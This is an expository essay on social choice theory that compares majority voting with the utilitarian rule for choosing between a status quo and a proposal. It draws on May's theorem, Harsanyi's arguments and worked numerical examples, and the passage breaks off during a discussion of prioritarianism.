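# Majority Voting or the Greatest Total Welfare: Choosing Between a Status Quo and a Proposed Policy

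## Two rules for choosing between a status quo and a proposal

Majority rule and the utilitarian rule are two ways for a group to decide whether to keep its present policy or adopt a proposed one. Under majority rule, the members vote, and the policy with more votes wins. Under the utilitarian rule, someone works out how well off each member would be under each policy, and the group chooses the policy with the higher average. Committees, legislatures and referendums mostly follow majority rule. Health economists come closer to the utilitarian rule when they add up the years of healthy life that a treatment gives to different patients. The two rules can give different results when a proposal helps many people a little and harms a few people a lot, because a vote records which policy a person prefers but not by how much.

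The choice between a status quo and a proposal is a problem in social choice theory, which List's *Social Choice Theory* describes as the study of collective decision procedures, which turn individual votes, preferences or welfare into one decision for everybody. Much of that theory deals with three or more options, where majority preferences can form a cycle. If a third of a group ranks x over y over z, another third y over z over x, and the rest z over x over y, then two thirds prefer x to y, two thirds y to z, and two thirds z to x. No cycle can form with only two options, but the option that benefits more people may still not be the one that produces the greater total welfare.

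### The rules and a worked example

Call the policy now in force A, the status quo, and the policy that might replace it B, the proposal. People already live under A, so anyone can observe its results, while the results of B are guesswork until somebody tries it. Each person has a utility under each policy, u(A) and u(B), a number for how well off that policy leaves them. Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, puts these numbers on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives each rule a one-line definition:

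- **Majority rule:** adopt B if P[u(B) > u(A)] > ½, that is, if more than half the people have higher utility under B.
- **Utilitarian rule:** adopt B if E[u(B)] > E[u(A)], that is, if average utility over the whole population is higher under B.

If the inequality is reversed, the group keeps A. The average in the utilitarian rule is called welfare. Utilitarians traditionally use the total, but the total and the average always rank A and B the same way because both policies apply to the same people. Both rules have formal defences. The best known are Kenneth May's 1952 theorem for majority rule and John Harsanyi's arguments for adding up utilities.

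Suppose 100 people each have a welfare of 0.70 under the status quo. The proposal would raise 60 of them to 0.75 and lower the other 40 to 0.60.

| | People | Utility under A | Utility under B | Change per person | Change for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 60 | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.05 | +3 |
| Opponents | 40 | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.10 | −4 |
| Everyone | 100 | 0.70 | 0.69 (average) | −0.01 (average) | −1 |

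The proposal wins by 60 votes to 40, but welfare falls from 0.70 to 0.69. This happens even though the count is honest and each of the 60 is right to think that B is better for them. The losers end up only a tenth of the scale worse off, so the example doesn't depend on a catastrophic loss. With a split of 60 to 40, the proposal lowers welfare whenever the average loss is more than one and a half times the average gain.

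The two rules can also conflict in the opposite direction. If 40 people would rise from 0.70 to 0.80 and 60 would fall to 0.65, the proposal loses the vote by the same margin, even though it would raise average welfare to 0.71. Majority voting can therefore block useful changes as well as pass harmful ones.

### The median change and the mean change

The two rules are easier to compare if we replace each person's two utilities with the change between them, d = u(B) − u(A). The sign of d determines how the person votes, and its absolute value is the person's intensity, or how much the choice matters to them.

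When the 100 people in the example are ordered from the largest loss to the largest gain, the first 40 have a change of −0.10 and the other 60 have a change of +0.05. The midpoint, between the 50th and 51st person, falls among the supporters, so the median change is +0.05. The median is always positive when more than half the changes are positive and negative when more than half are negative, so majority rule follows the sign of the median change. The utilitarian rule compares average welfare under the two policies. The difference between those averages equals the average of the individual changes, so this rule follows the sign of the mean change, which is −0.01 here.

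The median and mean of a population's gains and losses can differ because the mean is more sensitive to extreme values. Making the opponents' losses ten times larger would lower the mean sharply but leave the median unchanged. Manski calls a population concordant when the median and mean have the same sign, so that the vote and the welfare comparison pick the same policy. If the gains and losses are spread symmetrically around a central value, the median and mean are equal, so the population is concordant. Whether real populations are close to symmetrical is an empirical question.

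### Cardinal utility and comparison between persons

Saying that welfare fell from 0.70 to 0.69 assumes much more about what the numbers mean than majority rule does. Majority rule uses only whether each person's u(B) is above or below their own u(A), so the vote stays the same if the numbers change but each person's ranking of A and B does not. Numbers that carry only an order are called ordinal.

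The utilitarian rule needs cardinal utility, in which the size of a difference also has meaning. Manski gives the quality-adjusted life year as a practical example. Health economists who use it score death at 0 and perfect health at 1, and they want a gain from 0.2 to 0.4 to be worth as much as a gain from 0.6 to 0.8. Similarly, the zero and the size of a degree on a temperature scale are conventions, but it makes sense to say that one day's warming was twice another's.

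A cardinal scale for each person is still not enough, because it doesn't relate one person's units to anyone else's. The sum also requires interpersonal comparability, the assumption that one person's gain can be measured against another's loss. List distinguishes several kinds of comparison, two of which matter here. A comparison of levels concerns how well off people are, for example that Ann is better off than Ben. A comparison of units concerns how much they gain or lose, for example that Ben would lose twice as much from the proposal as Ann would gain. The utilitarian rule doesn't need comparisons of levels, and some arithmetic on the example shows why.

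Suppose each of the 40 opponents actually has a higher utility than the figures show under both policies, 0.90 under A and 0.80 under B. Average utility is now 0.78 under A and 0.77 under B. The averages change, but the difference is still −0.01, because adding the same constant to a person's utility under both policies leaves the difference between them unchanged. This holds even if the constant is different for every person.

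Maximin, which List links to the philosopher John Rawls, depends instead on welfare levels. Under this rule, the group prefers the policy whose worst-off member is better off. On the original figures, the group rejects the proposal because the lowest level falls from 0.70 to 0.60. On the shifted figures, the supporters have the lowest level, which rises from 0.70 to 0.75, so the group accepts the proposal.

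Changing the units, however, can change the utilitarian rule's choice. If the supporters' utilities stay the same and the opponents' are halved, each opponent goes from 0.35 to 0.30. The opponents' losses now total 2 and the supporters' gains still total 3, so the rule switches to the proposal. Yet each opponent still prefers A and would make the same choices in every other matter, including gambles. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) concludes that, because such rescaling leaves choices unchanged, data on choices can never reveal how intense one group's preferences are relative to another's. The planner or analyst who adds up the utilities must therefore choose the scale.

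Some economists have refused to compare utilities between people at all. Kenneth Arrow, whose work founded modern social choice theory, held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". List thinks whether utilities can be compared depends on what utility is. If it is a feeling that only its owner can experience, comparing it between people is hard to justify. The comparison is easier if utility is something more public, such as the resources a person has or what they are able to do and be. Manski assumes that utilities are comparable, and anyone in this debate has good reason to start there, because the complaint that the 60 voters made the group worse off cannot be stated without comparable utilities.

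### Why voters can be honest, and what the model leaves out

The vote share, p, is the fraction of voters who choose the proposal. It is useful only if people vote for the policy they prefer, and with two options and majority rule, they have no reason to do otherwise. A ballot affects the result only when the rest of the count is close, and then a vote for B can only help B. So a voter who prefers B never gets a better result by voting for A, however everyone else votes.

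This protection is lost when there are more than two options. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that when at least three options can win, any rule that accepts every possible set of rankings and always names a single winner is either a dictatorship or sometimes lets a voter get a better result by lying about their ranking. List gives an example with 15 voters, four options and the Borda count, under which an option earns four points for each first place, three for each second, two for each third and one for each last. Option z wins with 52 points to 51 for x. If one voter whose true order is y, x, z, w instead ranks x first and z last, x beats z by 52 to 51, a result that voter prefers.

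Limiting the choice to two options does not by itself stop people from gaining by misreporting their preferences. If the group averaged people's reports of how much they would gain or lose, a supporter of B could pull the result toward B by reporting a gain of 0.30 instead of the true 0.05. Majority rule prevents this kind of exaggeration because voters report only which option they prefer.

The model usually includes several simplifying assumptions. Manski makes voting compulsory, though he adds that a large random sample of voters would do nearly as well. He also assumes that nobody is indifferent between A and B, and the usual treatment ignores tied votes. The most important assumption is that each person votes for the policy that gives them more utility, which means both that people vote in their own interest and that they know what it is.

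Either claim can fail. Since nobody has yet lived under B, voters must predict how it will affect them. If 15 of the 40 opponents in the example wrongly expected to gain, the proposal would win by 75 to 25 and welfare would still drop to 0.69. People also sometimes act against their own inclinations. Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, describe a man with a month's pay in his hand who would like nothing better than to disappear but goes home to his family out of duty. They object to saying that he "prefers" to go home. If a citizen votes for a tax out of the same sense of duty, the vote is weak evidence about that citizen's own welfare. The simplifications are still fair to majority rule, because if the vote can lower welfare even when everyone turns out and judges correctly, the rule itself must be the cause.

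### How the dispute began

The debate over whether policy should benefit the most people or produce the greatest total welfare is about as old as utilitarianism. Manski notes that Riley's 1990 article "Utilitarian Ethics and Democratic Government" cites commentaries on the subject in political philosophy and legal scholarship from the early 1800s onward. Earlier, in 1776, Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, declared "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" to be the measure of right and wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* traces this famous phrase to the Italian law reformer Cesare Beccaria, who used it in 1764 as a test for laws. The phrase combines both aims, but in the example of the 100 people, different policies achieve them.

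Bentham's method of calculation clearly depends on amounts of pleasure and pain. For each person affected by an act, he wanted the pleasures and pains summed and a balance struck, and then everyone's balances added together. Gustafsson (2018), in *Bentham's Binary Form of Maximizing Utilitarianism*, argues that the comparison is always between doing the act and not doing it, with an averted pain counting as a pleasure. Earlier interpreters had taken Bentham to approve of any act that produced more pleasure than pain. Gustafsson responds with a case in which an act yields 2 units of pleasure and 1 of pain, while refraining yields 3 of pleasure and none of pain. The act has a positive balance but is the worse choice. On this reading, Bentham's method is the utilitarian rule for choosing between a proposal and a status quo, stated in terms of how much each person gains or loses.

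The slogan came into political use later. Burns, in *Happiness and Utility* (2005), describes how it all but vanished from Bentham's published work for some forty years and returned around 1820, by which time Bentham was a radical democrat. James Mill, Bentham's collaborator, used it in an article on government for the 1820 supplement to the *Encyclopædia Britannica*. These writings attacked what Bentham called the "ruling few", who governed for their own benefit at the expense of the "subject many". Opposing such rulers serves both the greater number of people and the greater total happiness, so a reformer has little reason to ask which matters more, but the question becomes pressing once the many rule.

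Bentham eventually asked this question. In 1822 he still thought "the greatest number" was the right phrase wherever one person's happiness competed with another's. By 1829, in an essay written during the controversy over Thomas Macaulay's attack on Mill's article, he had rejected it. He wrote that if you divide a community into a majority and a minority and count only the feelings of the majority, "loss, not profit, is the result of the operation". His examples were the Catholics of Great Britain and the Protestants of Ireland, because the phrase could justify the local majority in enslaving either group. His claim isn't true of every majority decision. If the 40 opponents had lost only 0.05 each, the proposal would have raised total welfare. But Bentham was right that we can't distinguish the harmless cases from the harmful ones by counting only the majority's feelings. He decided in the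 same essay that the principle should be called simply "the greatest happiness principle".

In American political science, the same worry became known as the intensity problem. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Robert Dahl asked what should happen if a bare majority slightly prefers one policy and a minority almost as large very strongly prefers the other. He thought that "probably no one would advocate" majority rule in every such situation. Henry Mayo replied in 1960 that the case was artificial. He granted that it looked absurd for a lukewarm majority to overrule a passionate minority, but expected this to happen, if at all, only with "alienated or permanent" minorities. Kendall and Carey objected that Mayo offered no other justification for his stance, and that Dahl appealed to the stability of the political system without giving an ethical reason to let the minority win.

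In Kendall and Carey's own example, two couples have finished dinner and must decide how to spend the evening. Three of the four have mild preferences, while Mr. Smith, who is tired, badly wants to sit and chat. Kendall and Carey observe that some theorists would let him have his way without further thought, but they themselves reject the idea that intense preferences should prevail merely because they are intense. A utilitarian can agree with them on this point. If an evening of bridge is worth 0.05 to each of the other three and lowers Mr. Smith's welfare by 0.10, the total gain of 0.15 exceeds his loss, and the group should play bridge.

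## The case for majority rule

Kendall and Carey's two couples could settle their evening with a show of hands, without asking how tired Mr. Smith is. Defenders of majority rule think this would treat him fairly even if he lost. *Five to Four*, an essay by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, lists three usual defences of majority decision: it is efficient, it finds the objectively best answer, or it respects political equality. Efficiency alone doesn't justify choosing majority rule, since tossing a coin is quicker. The second defence, like the claim that majorities usually serve welfare, justifies the vote as a means to good results. Only the third, political equality, would still hold when the majority had chosen badly.

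Waldron makes the case by considering a citizen who must obey a law she thinks is wrong. The arguments for the law haven't persuaded her, and she may be reasonable in resisting them. Her fellow citizens can still tell her that they gave her opinion as much weight as they could without giving anyone else's less weight than hers. If she asks why her side's votes didn't count for more, they can answer that the losers of any vote could ask the same.

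### May's theorem

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, gave this idea of equal treatment a mathematical form. A voting rule for two options takes a list of ballots and returns A, B or a tie. May required it to return exactly one of these for every possible list, and to meet three further conditions:

- **Anonymity:** if voters swap ballots with each other, the result stays the same. Only the number of votes on each side matters.
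- **Neutrality:** if every voter switches sides, the result switches too, and a tie stays a tie.
- **Positive responsiveness:** if an option is winning or tied, and someone moves towards it while nobody else changes, that option wins.

Majority rule meets all of these conditions. May proved that no other rule does, and an example with 100 voters and no abstentions shows why.

1. Suppose the vote splits 50 to 50 and the rule picks B. Now have all 100 voters switch sides. By neutrality, the rule must pick A. But there are still 50 ballots on each side, and by anonymity the same numbers must give the same result as before, which was B. The contradiction rules out B, and the same reasoning rules out A, so an even split has to be a tie.
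2. Let one A voter switch to B. By positive responsiveness the tie breaks, and B wins by 51 to 49. Further switches keep B ahead, all the way to 100 to 0.
3. By neutrality, A must win whenever it has 51 votes or more.

These steps cover every possible count, so majority rule is the only rule left. May also allowed voters to be indifferent, so the argument works for groups with an odd number of members too, starting with one voter indifferent and the rest evenly split.

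*A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision* (Hansen, 2009), which takes its title from May's paper, gives examples of rules that each fail one condition but satisfy the others. Counting one person's ballot twice violates anonymity. Requiring a two-thirds vote for one option violates neutrality. Declaring a tie unless everyone agrees violates positive responsiveness, because one person changing their vote usually doesn't change the result.

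Neutrality is the condition most open to dispute when one option is a status quo. List thinks a bias towards one side may sometimes be right, as with the presumption of innocence in a jury trial. Since the results of B are uncertain, a cautious group might reasonably require more than a bare majority to adopt it. May's theorem also applies only to choices between two options. Hansen quotes Kenneth Arrow's observation that with three or more options, many methods meet May's conditions, including plurality voting and adding up ranks.

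### Equal respect when people disagree

May's conditions describe equal treatment but don't explain why a group owes it to its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* describes one explanation from the philosopher Peter Singer. When people insist on different ways of arranging their shared life, each in effect claims to be dictator. These claims can't all succeed, and an equal vote is a compromise in which everyone gives up the same amount. But people may also disagree about whether to vote, then about how to settle that disagreement, and so on without end.

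Thomas Christiano's argument avoids the regress because it starts from people's interests. He thinks a society should advance its members' interests equally, and in a way that they can see to be equal, an ideal he calls public equality. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* explains why this ideal leads to voting. People grow up in different parts of society and want different things, and they tend either to assume that others' interests resemble their own or to play those interests down. Even honest people will therefore disagree about how well off others are and whose loss is greater. If the group adopts a contested measure of well-being, some members will have reason to think that it undercounts their interests. But everyone can see whether each person has one vote, and anyone with less than an equal say would have good reason to suspect that the others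 valued her interests less.

This is a serious challenge to the utilitarian rule. In the 60 to 40 example, each opponent loses twice what each supporter gains, but only by stipulation. In a real dispute the supporters might sincerely deny that ratio, and a group that acted on the opponents' estimate would be putting one side's judgement above the other's.

Charles Beitz called the inference from equal respect to majority decision "implausibly narrow", because respect for people covers not only their opinions but also what a decision does to them. Waldron replied that citizens disagree about exactly that, so the procedure should stay neutral. Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, rejects this reply and thinks that disagreement alone doesn't oblige a government to be neutral. Christiano's argument is less exposed to Beitz's criticism, since it begins with interests and reaches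 equal votes only because people can't agree on how to compare them. But it then depends on how deep that disagreement goes. If nearly everyone accepts that one side has far more to lose, the case for ignoring that difference is much weaker.

Equality alone also doesn't require majority rule. In *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, Saunders considers a procedure in which everyone votes and a single selected ballot decides the outcome. If the draw is random, each voter has the same chance of deciding, and a minority of 40 out of 100 voters has a 40% chance of getting its way. May's theorem excludes such a lottery only because it requires the same ballots always to give the same result. A defender of majority rule can object that the lottery would give one dissenter a 1% chance of overruling 99 people. That objection is sensible, but it relies on the premise that larger numbers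 should prevail, which goes beyond the premise that everyone should count equally.

### Who would do the measuring

The utilitarian rule gives power over the result to whoever estimates the gains and losses and puts them on one scale. In the 60 to 40 example, an official who marked down the opponents' losses by slightly more than a quarter would turn the proposal's net loss into a net gain. The opponents would struggle to prove the official wrong, because data on people's choices can't determine the right scale. Under majority rule, a recount can expose a false tally.

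This matters even if the official isn't corrupt. Officials are as prone as anyone to the biases Christiano describes, and people whose lives are unlike the official's have the most to fear from them. The philosopher Niko Kolodny adds a concern about status. Political decisions involve force, and control over force usually determines who holds other kinds of power, so people with more of that control stand above the rest. An official whose estimates decide which policy the state enforces has much more of it than any voter.

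This argument is strongest against estimates that officials make case by case. A fixed public formula, such as the quality-adjusted life year, gives officials less discretion, although somebody still has to choose the formula. Majority voting also leaves officials some power, because whoever drafts the proposal decides what people vote on.

### Majority rule when intensities are comparable

May's theorem can't justify ignoring how strongly people feel, because it assumes ballots that record only which option each person prefers. A voter who would lose a home and a voter who would save five minutes a day submit the same kind of ballot. Any rule that satisfies May's conditions must count their votes equally, even when their circumstances are known.

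Eguia and Xefteris work out what happens when the rule can use the size of each person's gain or loss as well. They keep anonymity and neutrality, and require that an option never does worse because people gain more from it. They add three technical conditions. Very small changes in utility must not reverse a clear ranking, people whom a comparison doesn't affect must not influence it, and changing everyone's unit by the same factor must make no difference. The rules that meet all of these adopt B when the following sum is positive:

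W = Σ sgn(dᵢ) |dᵢ|^ρ, with ρ > 0

Here dᵢ is person i's change in utility, and sgn(dᵢ) is +1 for a gain and −1 for a loss. The formula raises the size of each change to the power ρ (rho), which sets how much intensity matters, and subtracts the losses from the gains. At ρ = 1 the formula is the utilitarian rule. As ρ falls towards 0, every change counts nearly equally and the result approaches majority rule. As ρ grows without limit, the person with the most at stake decides. In the 60 to 40 example, the proposal wins if ρ is below about 0.58 and loses if it is above.

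Anonymity and neutrality don't favour majority rule over the utilitarian rule, because both rules satisfy them. Majority rule fails one of the new conditions, because a whole vote switches sides when someone's gain of 0.001 becomes a loss of 0.001. This is why the formula approaches majority rule but never equals it. Eguia and Xefteris treat ρ as an ethical choice that the mathematics doesn't settle. A defender of majority rule can still argue for keeping ρ near zero, but must base the argument on equal respect and distrust of whoever measures the gains and losses.

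### The complaint of an intense minority

Suppose a town votes for a road that will slightly shorten most residents' journeys but run through the homes of a few. The people who lose their homes clearly have more at stake. They can call the decision unfair without appealing to total welfare, because the town claimed to care equally about everyone's interests and then gave a trivial interest the same weight as a vital one. Some philosophers conclude that people with more at stake in a decision should have more voting power. The political theorist Sean Ingham includes intensity of preference in his definition of political equality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that groups of the same size are equals when each can get what it wants with the same intensity of preference.

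But losing a vote doesn't by itself make someone a victim. In *Balancing Democracy*, Nitzan and Nitzan distinguish the tyranny of the majority from what they call majority decisiveness, in which the majority wins however strongly the minority feels. Decisiveness is less alarming because the winners may be different people each time and the policy they choose may be just. Waldron similarly distinguishes the people who were outvoted from the people whose rights were at issue. Someone can be outvoted on a question about other people's rights without being wronged. He thinks it makes sense to speak of tyranny when the two groups are the same people and the decision was unjust, and he expects this to be uncommon in a society where most people take each other's rights seriously.

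That defence suits votes that express opinions about what is right, but it helps much less when people vote for whatever benefits them, as they do in the model of A and B. In that model, the people harmed by the proposal are exactly those who vote against it, so the overlap that worries Waldron always occurs. He also accepts a limit on majority voting that he credits to Ronald Dworkin. Passengers in an overcrowded lifeboat shouldn't vote on which of them goes overboard, though they may vote on whether to draw straws or make the oldest person leave.

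### Rights, shifting coalitions and bargaining

One reply is to bar the majority from imposing the gravest losses. Christiano thinks this limit follows from the argument for voting itself, since a group that votes in order to treat its members publicly as equals can't use the vote to strip some of them of their basic rights. Waldron objects that people disagree about rights too, and doubts that courts settle such disputes better than legislatures. Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, answers that courts needn't be better. He would give both bodies a veto over laws that might reasonably be thought to violate fundamental rights. Two vetoes should stop more violations than one, though they would also block some harmless laws.

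Defenders of majority rule concede quite a lot to its critics when they put rights beyond the reach of a vote. If a majority may not take away someone's freedom of worship, some losses are being treated as too serious to be decided by counting votes. That is a judgement about stakes, made in advance for a whole class of cases, and it is a rough one. A shopkeeper whose trade collapses after a bypass opens may lose a great deal without losing any right. Protecting rights in this way also means the rule is no longer even-handed. Nitzan and Nitzan note that constitutional limits favour the minority, while a supermajority requirement usually favours the status quo. According to reading notes on Dahl's *Preface* at adambrown.info, he thought that neither judicial review nor the equal representation of states in the US Senate solved the intensity problem, and that no constitutional or procedural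 rule could.

Another reply is that coalitions shift from issue to issue, so today's losers can expect to be among tomorrow's winners. On this view, majority rule is fair over a long series of decisions, though any one of them may be unfair. But a group can win most votes and still end up worse off. If it gains 0.01 in each of nine votes and loses 0.20 in the tenth, its net loss is 0.11.

Some groups hardly ever win a vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives indigenous peoples within larger societies as an example of a persistent minority produced by voting blocs, and adds that such a minority can suffer even when the majority means well. Christiano holds that the existence of a persistent minority violates public equality and weakens the majority's claim to the minority's obedience. Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, goes further and argues that majoritarianism ultimately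 conflicts with political equality, because it overlooks the power that numbers give. If so, federalism and similar checks on the majority can serve democracy. This is the most damaging of the objections because it appeals to equality, the value that was supposed to justify majority rule.

The last reply is that groups bargain, which lets the intensity of their preferences affect the result without any official measuring it. In 1959, Dahl described democratic politics as rule by coalitions of minorities, each of which mostly cares about the few policies that touch its members' daily lives. For example, there might be three equal groups of farmers, commuters and shopkeepers. One proposal makes each farmer 0.10 worse off and everyone else 0.02 better off, and a second does the same with commuters as the losers. If each group votes on each proposal separately according to its own interests,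 both pass by two to one, and the farmers and commuters each end up 0.08 worse off. If the farmers and commuters agree to oppose both proposals, both fail, and each of the two groups gives up a gain of 0.02 to avoid a loss of 0.10.

Vote trading can also hurt people outside the deal. Suppose one project gives each farmer 0.05 and costs everyone else 0.04, and another does the same for commuters. Both would fail if voted on separately. If the farmers and commuters trade support, both pass, the traders gain 0.01 each, and every shopkeeper loses 0.08. Groups also need to organise before they can bargain, and the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that powerful economic interests are the most likely to do so and will spread the costs over everyone else. Anyone who defends majority rule by pointing to bargaining accepts that the intensity of preferences should influence policy,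 but leaves that influence to those well placed to make a deal. The defence also doesn't apply to a group facing a single choice between A and B, because its members have no other votes to trade.

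## The case for the greatest total welfare

A group facing a single choice between A and B can't protect a minority with strong preferences by trading votes, but it can compare what the two sides stand to gain and lose. Utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick assumed, without defending it, that this meant adding up everyone's gains and losses. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit the economist John Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for doing so.

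### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi began by asking how a moral judgement differs from an ordinary preference. His 1977 essay *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* describes a millionaire who prefers capitalism because socialism would probably turn him into a badly paid minor official. Nobody would call that a moral judgement. It would become one if he chose between the two systems as though he had the same chance of landing in any position in either. Harsanyi's argument has three premises:

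1. One policy is morally better than another if a rational and sympathetic observer would prefer it, given an equal chance of being each person affected.
2. The observer follows expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. This means multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adding the results and choosing the option with the highest total.
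3. When the observer imagines being Ann, the observer takes on Ann's tastes and circumstances and ranks the options as she would.

An observer who has an equal chance of being any of n people weights each person's utility by 1/n. The observer therefore prefers the policy with the higher average utility, which is the utilitarian rule.

In the 60 to 40 example, the observer has a 60% chance of ending up at 0.75 and a 40% chance of ending up at 0.60. The expected utility is 0.69, compared with a certain 0.70 under the status quo, so the observer rejects the proposal. An observer who followed majority rule would accept it, because winning is more likely than losing. But nobody sensible chooses bets that way, since it would mean staking a house to win a dollar whenever the odds were slightly better than even. This is probably the most persuasive argument for the utilitarian rule, because it doesn't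 rely on special sympathy for minorities.

John Rawls used a similar thought experiment, the "veil of ignorance", but concluded that people behind the veil would choose maximin, which ranks options only by how well off the worst-off person is. According to Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, Rawls objected that Harsanyi's observer gambles with the most basic institutions of society. Harsanyi replied that considering only the worst case is a highly irrational way to decide. Harsanyi's argument is stronger for everyday policy, since almost any useful project could leave someone slightly worse off than the worst-off person is now. Rawls's caution makes more sense for choosing a constitution.

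### Why the values add up

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave another argument, now known as the aggregation theorem, which doesn't ask anyone to imagine being someone else. It concerns prospects, which are options whose outcomes depend on chance. In its modern form, the theorem has these premises:

1. Each person's ranking of prospects satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
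2. The moral ranking of prospects satisfies them too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this a Pareto principle.

The conclusion is that the moral ranking follows a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ, with every weight aᵢ > 0

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the addition with an example equivalent to a coin toss. In one lottery, Ann and Bob both receive a benefit on heads and neither does on tails. In another, Ann alone receives it on heads and Bob alone on tails. Each of them has a 50% chance of the benefit in both lotteries, so by the Pareto principle the two lotteries are equally good.

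By the second premise, the value of a lottery is the average of the values of its outcomes. If "neither benefits" has a moral value of zero, the first lottery is worth half the value of "both benefit". The second is worth half the value of "only Ann benefits" plus half the value of "only Bob benefits". Since the lotteries are equal in value, the value of benefiting both must be the sum of the values of benefiting each alone. The proof assumes that all these combinations are possible, an assumption Harsanyi did not state explicitly in 1955.

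The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Halving the opponents' weight in the 60 to 40 example has the same effect as halving their utilities, so a planner could adopt the proposal without violating any of its premises.

Comparability closes this gap because it lets us state a principle of impartiality. Under this principle, an outcome becomes neither better nor worse when people merely swap levels of well-being. Suppose Ann is at 0.75 and Bob at 0.60, and they trade places. If the two outcomes are equally good, Bob's rise from 0.60 to 0.75 must count for as much as Ann's fall from 0.75 to 0.60. The same reasoning applies to any two people and any two levels, so everyone's weight is the same. Without comparability, it would make no sense to say that Ann and Bob had traded places.

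### Which condition makes intensity count

It is also possible to reach the sum without any lotteries. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, consider a planner who ranks three or more options using everyone's utilities. The ranking must be complete and consistent, and it must meet four conditions:

- Independence: the ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities under those two.
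- Strong Pareto: an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody ranks higher.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person has which utilities.
- Invariance to individual origins: the ranking stays the same if the planner adds a constant to one person's utilities under every option, or multiplies everyone's utilities by the same positive number.

They proved that the utilitarian sum is the only rule that meets all of these conditions. The invariance condition allows intensity to count because it lets the planner compare the sizes of people's gains and losses, but not their welfare levels. If the planner could compare neither, independence and strong Pareto would leave only dictatorship, by Arrow's theorem.

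A three-person example shows how the proof works. Under A, each person has a utility of 5. Under B, one person falls to 3 and the other two rise to 6, so B wins the vote by two to one.

| Step | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5, 5, 5 | 3, 6, 6 |
| Subtract the smaller figure in each position from both | 2, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Put each list in ascending order | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Subtract again | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
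| Put in order again | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

Invariance allows the subtractions, and anonymity and the other conditions together allow the reordering. Since the lists end up identical, A and B must be equally good. If the loser under B fell even slightly below 3, strong Pareto would make B worse, even though two of the three people would still prefer it.

Majority rule meets all four conditions when A and B are the only options. It fails when there are more, because its results don't form a consistent ranking. In a vote, the list (0, 1, 1) beats (2, 0, 0) by two to one, yet (0, 0, 2) ties with both. If one option is as good as each of two others, those two must be equally good. A defender of majority rule can reply that a vote isn't meant to measure goodness. D'Aspremont and Gevers leave room for this reply, since they say their planner is judging social welfare, not making a committee's decisions.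 Their theorem therefore bears on which policy is better for the group, and someone could accept it and still think that the group should vote.

### A sum from a principle about majorities

In 1975, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng derived the goal of maximizing total welfare from a premise that sounds like majority rule. He began with the limits of perception. A person may prefer 2 spoons of sugar in their coffee to 1.5 but be unable to taste the difference between 2 and 1.9999. People can therefore be indifferent to very small losses.

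Ng's Weak Majority Preference criterion applies to a choice between two options, x and y, when nobody prefers y. Under the criterion, x is better for the group if at least half its members prefer x, with a slight adjustment for odd-numbered groups. The rest may be a little worse off under x, as long as they can't tell.

Take four people, Ann, Ben, Cat and Dan, and let one unit be the point at which a change becomes just noticeable.

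1. Suppose Ann and Ben gain slightly more than a unit while Cat and Dan lose slightly less than one. By the criterion, welfare rises. If the gains are slightly too small to notice and the losses slightly large enough, welfare falls. Assuming that welfare doesn't jump, it stays the same when Ann and Ben gain exactly one unit and Cat and Dan lose exactly one.
2. Now let Ann and Cat gain one unit while Ben and Dan lose one. Again welfare stays the same.
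3. Over the two changes, Ann has gained two units, Dan has lost two, and Ben and Cat are back where they started.

A gain of two units for one person therefore cancels a loss of two for another. Ng could have picked any two people, so a unit must count equally for everyone, and welfare is the sum of the units.

Ng's argument depends mostly on the freedom to choose any half of the group. The criterion covers only cases where one side notices the change and the other doesn't, but Ng regroups people to turn it into a rule for conflicts that both sides notice. If a just-noticeable change in the 60 to 40 example is 0.01, the supporters gain 300 units in total and the opponents lose 400, so the proposal fails despite its majority. Ng's premise agrees with majority rule only when the losers don't notice their loss and so would have no reason to vote against the proposal.

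The premise is also stronger than it looks. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that measuring well-being in just-noticeable steps assumes that each step is worth the same to everyone. A person with finer senses then gains more from the same rise in income. That is easy to accept if well-being consists only of felt pleasure. On other views, a loss that someone fails to notice might still be serious, and a noticeable gain for half the group might not outweigh it.

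### Does it matter who is badly off?

The most common objection is that the sum does not reflect how welfare is distributed. If one outcome leaves two people with 5 each and another leaves them with 10 and 0, the utilitarian rule ranks the outcomes equally.

Part of this complaint comes from confusing utility with money. An extra thousand dollars usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and utility figures already include that difference. As d'Aspremont and Gevers note, if people are otherwise alike and each extra dollar matters less than the last, an equal division of income gives the greatest total utility. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) observe in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* that being indifferent to how utility is distributed doesn't mean being indifferent to income inequality or to people's special needs.

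But someone can understand all this and still think, as prioritarians do, that a gain in utility matters more when it goes to a person who is worse off. A prioritarian applies a function that rises more slowly at higher levels, such as the square root, to each person's utility and then adds the results.

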